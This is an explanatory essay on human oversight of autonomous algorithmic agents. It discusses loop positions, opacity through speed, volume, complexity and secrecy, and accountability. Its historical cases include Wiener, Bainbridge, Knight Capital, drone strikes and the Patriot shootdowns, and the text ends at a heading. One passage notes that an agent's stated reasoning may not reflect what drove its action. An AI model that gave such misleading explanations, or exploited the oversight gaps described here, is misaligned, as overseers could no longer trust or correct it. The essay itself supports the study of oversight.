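# Opacity and human oversight of fully autonomous algorithmic agents

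## What it means for an agent's decisions to leave human view

An algorithmic agent is software that takes in information, chooses among actions and carries them out. Examples include a program that buys and sells shares and an AI system that reads and answers a person's email. People can hand a task to an agent and turn to something else, but they may then be unable to see what it decides, follow how it reached its decision, or stop it before it does harm. If it does cause harm, it can be hard to work out who should be held responsible. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have all written about these problems, usually under the heading of human oversight.

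Suppose a company uses an agent to read each invoice, work out which supplier sent it and instruct the bank to pay. An invoice for €4,800 arrives in the name of a packaging firm that the company has dealt with for years, but with a new bank account number. The firm may have changed banks, or somebody may have forged the invoice, but the agent treats it as genuine.

Similar software exists. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a product that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts and dates, and looks up the supplier in the company's records by registration number or by similarity of name and address. If it finds no exact match, it uses AI to search past transactions. Unlike the imagined agent, which goes on to pay, it stops after drafting a purchase invoice, which a person must approve before it enters the books.

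Programs that move money differ in how much agency they have. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so, affects the world with no person in between, behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long plan. A standing order that pays the rent on the first of each month acts directly, but it only follows fixed instructions. An agent that processes invoices has to work out how to get from a scanned page to a payment. The paper also distinguishes agency from autonomy, since a factory robot may run for a long time without an operator and still do nothing outside its fixed job.

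### Where the clerk stands

The company can require a clerk to approve each payment (a human "in the loop"), let the agent pay on its own while a clerk watches and can halt a payment ("on the loop"), or leave payments entirely to the agent ("out of the loop"). These terms come from the debate over military drones, and Danaher (2016) applied them in *The Threat of Algocracy* to any system that governs by algorithm.

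Whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on what happens when they do nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a person in the loop as a gate, without whose approval no money moves, and a person on the loop as a switch, who can only interrupt payments that go out by default. By this test, a compulsory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become. Danaher classifies at least one case differently. He places on the loop a tax system that issues recommendations and warrants by itself, although officials then choose whether to carry them out. If nothing happens until an official acts, the official seems to be a gate, and therefore in the loop.

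The answer also depends on the decision. Microsoft calls its Payables Agent autonomous, which is a fair description of the drafting, since the agent proceeds on its own and a user can stop it at any point. But a person is in the loop for posting the invoice to the accounts. New suppliers are handled similarly. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, the agent can fill in a supplier's record, but the record stays blocked until somebody unblocks it.

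An agent is fully autonomous when it can choose and act without human approval and without a human watching who could intervene in time. If a clerk has a halt button but could never press it before a transfer leaves, the agent is fully autonomous, even if the company's organisation chart places the clerk on the loop.

People have some influence over even a fully autonomous payment, because somebody gave the agent access to the bank account and perhaps set a spending limit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning this earlier stage into a proper form of oversight. People would write down the rules and values that govern the agent and the conditions under which it must stop and ask, then inspect what it did and revise the rules. A rule requiring a telephone call for any change of bank account would have caught the packaging invoice and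 brought the clerk back into the decision for that one payment. However, someone has to think of the rule before the forged invoice arrives.

### Four ways out of view

Opacity means that people cannot see or understand how a decision was reached, whatever the cause. Scholars have sorted its causes in several ways, but four are enough to cover the invoice office example: speed, volume, complexity and concealment.

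Speed is the first way a decision can leave the view of a clerk who is on the loop. The agent reads the packaging invoice, matches it to the supplier and instructs the bank in under two seconds, which is less time than the clerk needs to read the supplier's name. The payment is easy to follow, but it is over by the time anyone looks. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, treats letting a system act faster than humans can respond as a decision to give away control. The company could instead hold every payment until four in the afternoon. Baum and Laux would count a check during that hold as live supervision, because their criterion is whether the clerk can step in before the payment takes effect, however many hours that takes.

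Holding items for human review does little about their volume. Microsoft's product handles up to 100 emails a day and skips any email with more than 10 attachments, so in principle it could send a clerk 1,000 PDFs a day. Over eight hours without breaks, that leaves just under 29 seconds for each. The clerk could open and understand any one of them, but not all of them. People in this position tend to keep clicking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of close attention in someone who must approve one action after another.

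Small overcharges can also add up to a large loss without anyone noticing. Suppose a supplier adds a €15 handling charge that nobody agreed to. No clerk will phone the supplier about €15, but across 2,000 invoices the charge comes to €30,000. Baum and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for agents in general. If people review every small action, the agent saves them no work, but if they review only the overall pattern, the damage is done before they can see it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each step in a long chain and recommends human decisions at points chosen by the risk and reversibility of the action. For the kitchen company, that might mean a clerk checks only payments above €10,000, in which case the €4,800 invoice would go unseen by the company's own choice.

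Even with a whole morning to check a single invoice, a clerk may not be able to find out why the agent matched it to the packaging firm with high confidence despite the new account number. The clerk could read through a list of rules, but if the match came from a model that had learned from years of transactions, the grounds may lie in thousands of numerical weights that no sentence sums up. Danaher, following the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, separates systems whose workings people can put into ordinary language from those too complex for that, and points out that a person in or on the loop may be poorly placed to second-guess the results of the second kind. Microsoft's product displays reasons for its matches in a side panel, and these may well help. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its action, so a clerk who relies on the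 explanation alone is checking one output of the software against another.

Sometimes, though, a person knows perfectly well how the decision came about and keeps it back. This is secrecy: opacity produced on purpose, by withholding information that someone has. The firm that sells the software may refuse to show how the matching works because it regards the method as a trade secret. A finance manager may have exempted a cousin's business from the checks and left the exemption out of the documentation. Or the company may tell the packaging firm that "the system" rejected its invoice, while the reason sits on the clerk's screen. The supplier then faces an opaque decision that the clerk can read without difficulty, so it always makes sense to ask for whom a decision is opaque. (Danaher uses the word more narrowly. He reserves "opacity" for what people cannot comprehend, and he discusses the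 covert collection and use of personal data separately, as "hiddenness".)

The causes should be kept apart because they need different remedies. A court can order the software firm to hand over its files, but this would not make a learned model simple. More clerks would help with the 1,000 PDFs but not with a two-second transfer. An office can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one may only reveal another.

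### Seeing, understanding and being able to change

Even a good dashboard may not settle most of this. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency, argues that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. In the invoice office, these abilities can belong to different people.

The clerk sees the payment to the new account but doesn't know why the agent accepted it. An engineer at the software firm could explain why, but never sees this company's payments. The company's IT administrator can switch the agent off immediately, as administrators of Microsoft's product also can, but doesn't read invoices and so has no reason to intervene. The company loses the €4,800 even though the three together have everything they need to save it.

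Oversight can fail even if one person both sees and understands the problem. A trainee might notice the new number and know that the agent never checks for such changes, but have a login that cannot block a payment and a manager who is in a meeting when the trainee rings. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do) from causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference). The trainee has only the first. The paper also describes "pseudo-options", where people seem to have influence but do not. Examples would be a broken stop button or an office that habitually ignores the trainee's warnings. The paper's other two conditions for effective oversight are that overseers have enough self-control to keep their attention on the job and that they want to prevent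 the harm.

A person may also have the power to stop an agent without knowing enough to use that power well. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, list knowledge, observation, control and intervention as separate requirements, and remark that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot follow the agent's actions well enough to know when to press it. A clerk who cannot tell good payments from bad can halt all of them, but then honest suppliers also go unpaid. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a user in roughly this position, an "observer" who has activity logs and an emergency off switch but no other way to take part, and leaves open what should happen after somebody uses the switch.

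Human oversight means people monitoring a system with the knowledge, time and power to correct or stop it. This demanding definition excludes some people who have "oversight" in their job titles. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening, and they judge whether it works by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A clerk who approves every payment without reading it therefore provides no effective oversight. Baum and Laux reason differently but also conclude that such a clerk is not an overseer, despite being in the loop because payments require the clerk's approval.

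### Oversight before the payment, accountability after it

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these is missing, the arrangement is not accountability in Bovens's narrow sense. Publishing information is not enough, because it does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it.

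Oversight happens before and during the act, while accountability in this sense comes afterwards, so either can fail while the other works. Suppose nobody was watching when the €4,800 went to a forger. The finance director explains to the board who decided to run the agent unattended, takes the blame and loses a bonus. Accountability has worked, but the forger still has the money. Baum and colleagues defend a similar moral position, that whoever set the agent to work must answer for the result even without being at fault, because that person had the earlier opportunity to take precautions.

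Suppose instead that the clerk is alert and stops nearly every bad payment, but one honest supplier goes unpaid for months. When the supplier complains, the company refers the supplier to the software firm, which refers the supplier back to the company. Oversight was about as good as one could reasonably expect, yet nobody has to explain anything to the supplier.

A worse arrangement keeps only the appearance of human control and accountability. A company might put a clerk's name on every payment, give the clerk 29 seconds to look at each, and discipline the clerk when one turns out to be forged. Gaube and colleagues describe this as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the person in that position, who is better placed to absorb the blame than to prevent the damage.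 The arrangement arguably doesn't provide useful accountability either, because the clerk can explain little beyond having clicked.

An activity log, a stored record of what an agent did, when and with which tools, gives a forum something to examine but may not be enough to hold anyone accountable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the person responsible and to a procedure that can question the action and alter its consequences. Similarly, *The Khipu Problem* (2026) points out that a system can keep extensive logs and offer a persuasive rationale even when it is unclear which approval made the action permissible.

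In Microsoft's product, the agent has its own user identity in the accounting system, and the system attributes every action the agent takes to that identity. This prevents anyone from mistaking the agent's work for the clerk's, but it also means that the log identifies only a piece of software, which can't be held accountable. To trace responsibility to a person, the company also needs a record of who gave the agent its permissions and who agreed to answer for how it used them.

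## 1960–2012: Automation outruns its supervisors

The two-second payment raises an old worry in a new form. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine may finish a task before anyone understands how it is doing it, so that even a sound correction comes too late. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He presented the argument in a lecture in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published it the following May.

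### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener rejected the belief, comforting to many people, that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His best evidence was a checkers (draughts) program developed at IBM. It chose moves by adding up weighted factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to match the ones that had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

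Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he argued that this understanding might come too late. If it takes a week to work out why a program did something in a second, then criticism of the program, in his words, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He wanted human understanding to keep pace with machine performance, but he didn't explain how to achieve this.

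He also saw that an off switch would not be enough. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may be able to turn it off but lack the information needed to decide when. Sterz and colleagues later made much the same distinction between causal power and epistemic access.

One of Wiener's examples does not depend on the machine's speed. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, and it does exactly as instructed. By the time he learns that he should have stopped it, the factory has been making unsaleable bottles for six months, and he goes bankrupt. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a running machine should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

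Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints his main argument. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer also supplied. Apart from the occasional malfunction, its output contains nothing that was not put into it.

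This is a good answer to anyone who fears that computers will develop ambitions of their own, and it helps with accountability because it means a person is always behind what a machine does. But it doesn't answer the argument about time. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner even though it has no will. A program's rules may determine everything it will do, as the rules of arithmetic determine the product of two large numbers, but that doesn't help a supervisor who hasn't worked out the result before the machine acts on it.

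Wiener and Samuel may have disagreed less than they seemed to. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that the danger of computers getting the upper hand was essentially "intellectual laziness" among people who do not realise what machines can and cannot do. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat, and Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified" in view of the good that computers had done. But he also observed in the 1981 comments that Wiener, in 1952, had badly underestimated how fast and complex computers would become, which seems to support Wiener on the narrow question of whether people can keep up.

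### The ten-level scale

Wiener wrote about machines in general, but engineers designing particular ones needed a way to describe how much of a job the computer did and how much it left to the person. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Later writers mostly use the wording of a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which runs roughly as follows.

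| Level | What the computer does | What the person still has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The whole decision |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A choice among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A choice among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The freedom to take it or do something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts | A veto |
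| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Information after the event |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | An answer on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

The person's choice shrinks from level 3 onwards and disappears at level 6, where the action goes ahead unless somebody objects. Level 7 removes the veto. The person loses access to information last and more gradually. At level 8 they have to know there is something to ask about, and at level 9 they may get no answer even if they ask.

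At levels 1 to 5 a person is in the loop, and at level 6 a person is on the loop. From level 7 up, the person is out of the loop for any irreversible action. An agent that holds a company's payments until 4 p.m. so that a clerk can object is at level 6. If it instead pays in two seconds and then emails the clerk, it is at level 7. The scale doesn't set a minimum time for objections, so one second and one day both count as level 6, although an agent that gives a person one second to object is fully autonomous in practice.

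Sheridan later helped refine the scale. The 2000 paper divides a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allows a different level of automation at each. A hospital monitor, for instance, may measure a patient's pulse without human help but have no power to give a drug. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman raises a more basic objection. A single scale from human control to computer control implies that more automation always reduces human control, whereas he thinks good design can provide a great deal of both. A photographer whose camera sets its own focus and exposure still decides what to photograph and when.

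These objections matter if someone uses the scale to choose a design, though according to O'Reilly's book, the 1978 report was never intended for that purpose. The scale does describe well what a person may lose, and in what order, but it covers only what the system permits a person to do. It doesn't show whether someone with a veto would notice when to use it or know what to do next, which are questions for psychology.

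### Bainbridge's ironies

In February 1983 nine specialists met in Sarasota, Florida, to discuss "supervisory control", in which a person sets up, watches and occasionally adjusts a process that a computer runs. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of that meeting, admits that designers were still beginners at this kind of system. It adds that government and industry were adopting such systems anyway because the technology was available.

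The same year, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why the supervisor's job might be harder than it looked. The paper dealt mainly with process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that a designer who regards human operators as slow and unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

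Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged changes. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging around the target. Bainbridge says that after months of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. When the readings start to swing, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy.

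The operator also needs to understand the plant, and Bainbridge argues that this knowledge comes from using it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice does not stick. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were living off the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have those skills. (Researchers now raise a similar concern about people who hand their work to AI agents.)

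Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to do this and must act on very little information. The takeover is probably needed because something unusual is happening, so it demands more skill than normal.

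Operators may be unable even to keep watch and call for help. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, published in 1950, as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

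Automatic control may hide a developing fault. Suppose a valve begins to leak and the controller compensates by opening another one. The readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate, and by then the process may be out of control.

A further irony arises when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, faster and using more variables. The operator cannot check in real time that each decision is right, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. But it is odd to test the computer against human judgement if the company installed it because human judgement was not good enough for the task. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

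Bainbridge suggests that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, she argues, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If none is available and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Her last irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators almost never intervene.

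Bainbridge supports some of these steps with studies and others with little more than a sensible account of how skill works. Her claim about attention was the easiest to test in a laboratory.

### Two experiments from the 1990s

In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published a study of how well people catch the failures of an automatic monitor. Participants used a simplified flight simulation on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep a target centred with a joystick and manage the fuel in a set of tanks. An automatic system watched the engine gauges for faults, and participants had to step in only if it missed a fault.

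For some participants, the automatic system's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 14 of every 16 faults) or low (9 of every 16). For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the changing system detected 82% of the faults the system missed, compared with 33% for those with a constant one. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. People seem to check a consistent system less than a slightly unpredictable one.

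In a second experiment, participants who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the missed faults. The first group probably had trouble because they were reasonably attending to their two other jobs, not because the gauges were hard to read or half an hour was too long to watch them. This qualifies Bainbridge's point about vigilance, but employers still face the problem, because they usually automate a task to free somebody to do something else. Real failures are also much rarer than two in ten minutes, and an operator who sees one a year has even less reason to keep watching.

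In a 1995 paper, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens when people have to take over from automation. Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey under one of five arrangements. In the first, they worked unaided. In the second, an expert system recommended a route; in the third, it acted on its recommendation if the participant agreed; in the fourth, it acted unless the participant objected. In the fifth, it did everything. Then the expert system failed, and all the participants had to decide for themselves.

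After the failure, people who had worked under full automation were slower to make their first decision than people who had been working by hand. They also understood the situation less well, although they could report the basic facts about as accurately. The information had been in front of them, but they had not had to use it. Partial automation harmed understanding less, and Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from active to passive handling of information. The experiment was too short to test whether skills fade over months, so it confirms only the part of Bainbridge's argument about knowledge of the current situation.

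A 2013 accident involving a professional crew had some of the same features. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) quotes the official report on Asiana Airlines flight 214. The pilot wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode that instead began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control airspeed. Neither pilot noticed, nor did an observer in the cockpit. The aircraft lost height and then speed, and the crew tried to climb away at 100 feet, too late to avoid hitting the sea wall at San Francisco airport. Sheridan warns that people may need far longer to work out what has gone wrong and recover control than system designers expect.

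### Where automation has helped

The history of ground collision warnings suggests that automation can make people safer. A ground proximity warning system warns pilots that they are about to hit terrain, but depends on them to pull up. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes its replacement by automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes control if the pilot does not pull up and then informs the pilot, placing it at level 7. The US Air Force began fitting such a system to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Two years later, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn and could not have responded to a warning or used a veto. The system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

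*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) reports that automation that only gathers and analyses information can improve on unaided human performance even when its reliability is as low as 70%. The benefit is more easily lost when the automation chooses or carries out actions, because it then depends on whether people trust the automation about as much as its reliability warrants.

Bainbridge's own paper cites evidence that automation can help operators. In one study, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported planning further ahead when the autopilot was on, presumably because it left them free to think.

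The collision system's decision is unusually easy because the danger of hitting a mountain can be measured, there is hardly any time, and the one right response is to climb. Sheridan accepts that automation should take over when a person must act within a well-defined period, if only to gain time, but he asks how often designers can define such a period. An automatic share-trading system has no comparably clear danger to detect, and its mistakes may look just like its ordinary trades.

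### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

At the end of August 2012, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined case studies from three fields to see where Bainbridge's ironies persisted. A striking example had occurred on Wall Street that month. On the morning of 1 August, software at Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, made trades that nobody wanted for 45 minutes while staff tried to find out why. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, set out the facts in an order of October 2013.

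The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code for SMARS, its automated order router, so that its customers could take part. SMARS received a "parent" order, say to buy 1,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had bought them all. The new code was to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

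Power Peg had become dangerous in the meantime. A counter originally stopped it once the child orders had filled the parent order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to the router's servers but missed one of the eight. No other technician checked the work (Feldman, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*).

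The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when some early orders reached the router. An internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and identified the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails to a group of Knight employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

At 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without tracking how many shares it had already bought or sold. According to the SEC, while processing 212 small customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. That is almost 19,000 trades per customer order, or about 1,500 trades a second.

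Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technical staff tried to diagnose the fault while trading continued. They naturally suspected the code that was new that day and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. But the old function was still on those servers, and further orders now triggered it there too. Like Wiener's patient with ataxia, the staff had ample power to act, but they made matters worse because they did not know what was wrong.

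The people who watched the firm's finances were no better placed. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarm, so someone had to be looking at it to notice a problem. It also did not display the limits Knight had set for its accounts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others (shares it did not own and would have to buy back). Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. Within a year the firm had merged with a competitor, Getco, according to the news report *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015).

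Speed explains only part of this. Once the market opened, the router traded far faster than anyone could review. But the emails began 89 minutes before that, which was plenty of time to read one and check eight servers. The failure to act on them looks more like the problem Bainbridge described, where an alarm sounds and nobody is listening.

The regulator had already recognized the danger, and its 2010 market access rule was in force on the day of Knight Capital's losses. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to maintain controls and supervisory procedures for the risks involved. The controls must address erroneous and duplicate orders, as well as orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the firm or a customer. *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (SEC, 2013) announced a $12 million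 penalty in the first case under the rule. NYU Law's record of the case also lists a censure, an order to commit no further violations, and an independent consultant. Accountability in Bovens's sense worked reasonably well, although the penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost.

The regulator's order also describes safeguards that Knight should have had. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, these include controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. This is close to Bainbridge's advice that a process should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap, and a router, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop safely.

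Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the average rate Knight built up its positions that morning, it would have reached the limit in less than a second.

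## From 2001: Armed drones and who decides to strike

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries missiles or bombs. The United States first fired a missile from one in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001, and for years afterwards relied on two models, the Predator and the larger Reaper. A pilot flew the aircraft over a satellite link, often from a base in Nevada, and a person released every weapon. *Out of the Loop*, Schotland's essay on drone fiction and the law of war, accordingly describes US military drones as semi-autonomous. Both models had far less autonomy than Knight Capital's order router, although journalists sometimes called them killer robots.

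The public still learned very little about how these people chose whom to kill, mainly because of secrecy. The work was also split among so many people that even the participants could miss something important.

### How a strike comes about

The aircraft carries daylight and infrared cameras and a laser for guiding missiles. In the control station, the pilot sits beside a sensor operator, who steers the cameras and holds the laser on the target. An intelligence coordinator passes messages to and from them. Analysts at another base watch the same video and type what they see into a chat room. A commander, often the one responsible for troops nearby, decides whether the target is lawful and worth attacking. A military lawyer may advise, and staff may estimate the likely harm to civilians. If the commander clears the strike, the pilot fires.

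Decisions to kill a named person away from a battlefield involved more people. Under guidance that President Obama issued in May 2013, agencies nominated a target, government lawyers reviewed the case, and senior officials from several departments discussed it. The guidance required "near certainty" that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. The government released the guidance only in 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued.

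Information could get lost between all these people. On 21 February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada spent hours following three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan, because a US special forces team nearby feared an attack. David Cloud of the *Los Angeles Times* reconstructed the incident in 2011, partly from a transcript of the crew's conversation. Analysts in Florida had reported seeing children. The crew doubted it, and the commander on the ground came to believe the vehicles held armed men of fighting age. US helicopters then attacked, killing as many as 23 civilians. General Timothy McHale, who investigated, blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew and also criticised command posts that had failed to question it. Several officers received reprimands.

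People, not software, chose the target in Uruzgan. The analysts had noticed the children, but the person deciding whether to strike was relying on other people's summaries of the video. The invoice office had a similar problem, where one person could see the payment and another had the power to stop it.

Outsiders had much less evidence. Local people could count the dead and photograph the wreckage, but they could not see the video, the chat messages or the legal advice. Officials often would not even confirm that a strike by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had happened. In July 2016 the US government reported that its 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a news organisation in London that tracked the strikes, put civilian deaths at between 380 and 801, so even its lowest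 figure was more than three times the government's highest. The government did not list the individual strikes, so outsiders could not work out which ones accounted for the difference.

### Signature strikes

Officials usually knew the name of the person they were trying to kill, but in signature strikes they targeted people whose names they did not know. They selected people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, or "signature", that they associated with militants, such as moving explosives or training at a camp. The CIA used this method heavily in Pakistan from about 2008.

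Much depends on which pattern is used, and the government never published its list. In a 2013 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller collected signatures from press reports and compared them with the law of war. He thought some were adequate, such as evidence that people were planning attacks. He considered others inadequate, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, because they would also cover many civilians, such as farmers.

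Mistakes were also hard to discover afterwards, because officials who didn't know who somebody was before a strike couldn't simply check whether they had killed the right person. Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence proved them innocent. Under that rule, a signature that often picked out civilians could appear accurate for years.

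One mistake became public because the victims were Western hostages. In April 2015 Obama announced that a strike in January had killed Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian, whom al-Qaeda was holding in a compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. Officials had linked the compound to al-Qaeda without knowing who was inside. The people watching had plenty of time and the power to call off the attack, but hundreds of hours of surveillance had not revealed the hostages.

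Signature strikes are somewhat like software that sorts people into categories by their data, which partly explains why writers after 2012 used the drone as a model for civilian systems. But in signature strikes, people made the inferences and fired the weapons.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery is much closer to the supervised automation that worried Bainbridge. The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them by features such as speed and flight path, and the crew see the result as a symbol on a screen. The crew must approve each launch in one mode (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), while in the other the system fires unless they stop it (level 6).

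Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. The crew of a Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol for an approaching anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and killed both men on board the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in 2004.

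The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. A jet descending towards its base could meet those criteria. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms.

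Ten days later Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had displayed a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's history of autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018), an officer at a higher headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready, although nobody had ordered them to fire.

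A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the system in 2005. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that there had been many chances for error, with 60 Patriot units in the field and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, while Patriots engaged nine real ballistic missiles during the war. An operator who knew those figures would have had good reason to doubt the software when it identified a missile.

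Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Schotland, drawing on an article by Nicholas Mull, lists it among the weaknesses of keeping a person on the loop, along with the lack of time to intervene. Both probably played a part in 2003, but blaming the loss of the Tornado on blind trust would be harsh. The crew did query the aircraft, but they had almost no way to learn that they should use their veto. If the symbol had been correct, waiting for more information might have killed them.

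### *Losing Humanity* and the Pentagon's directive

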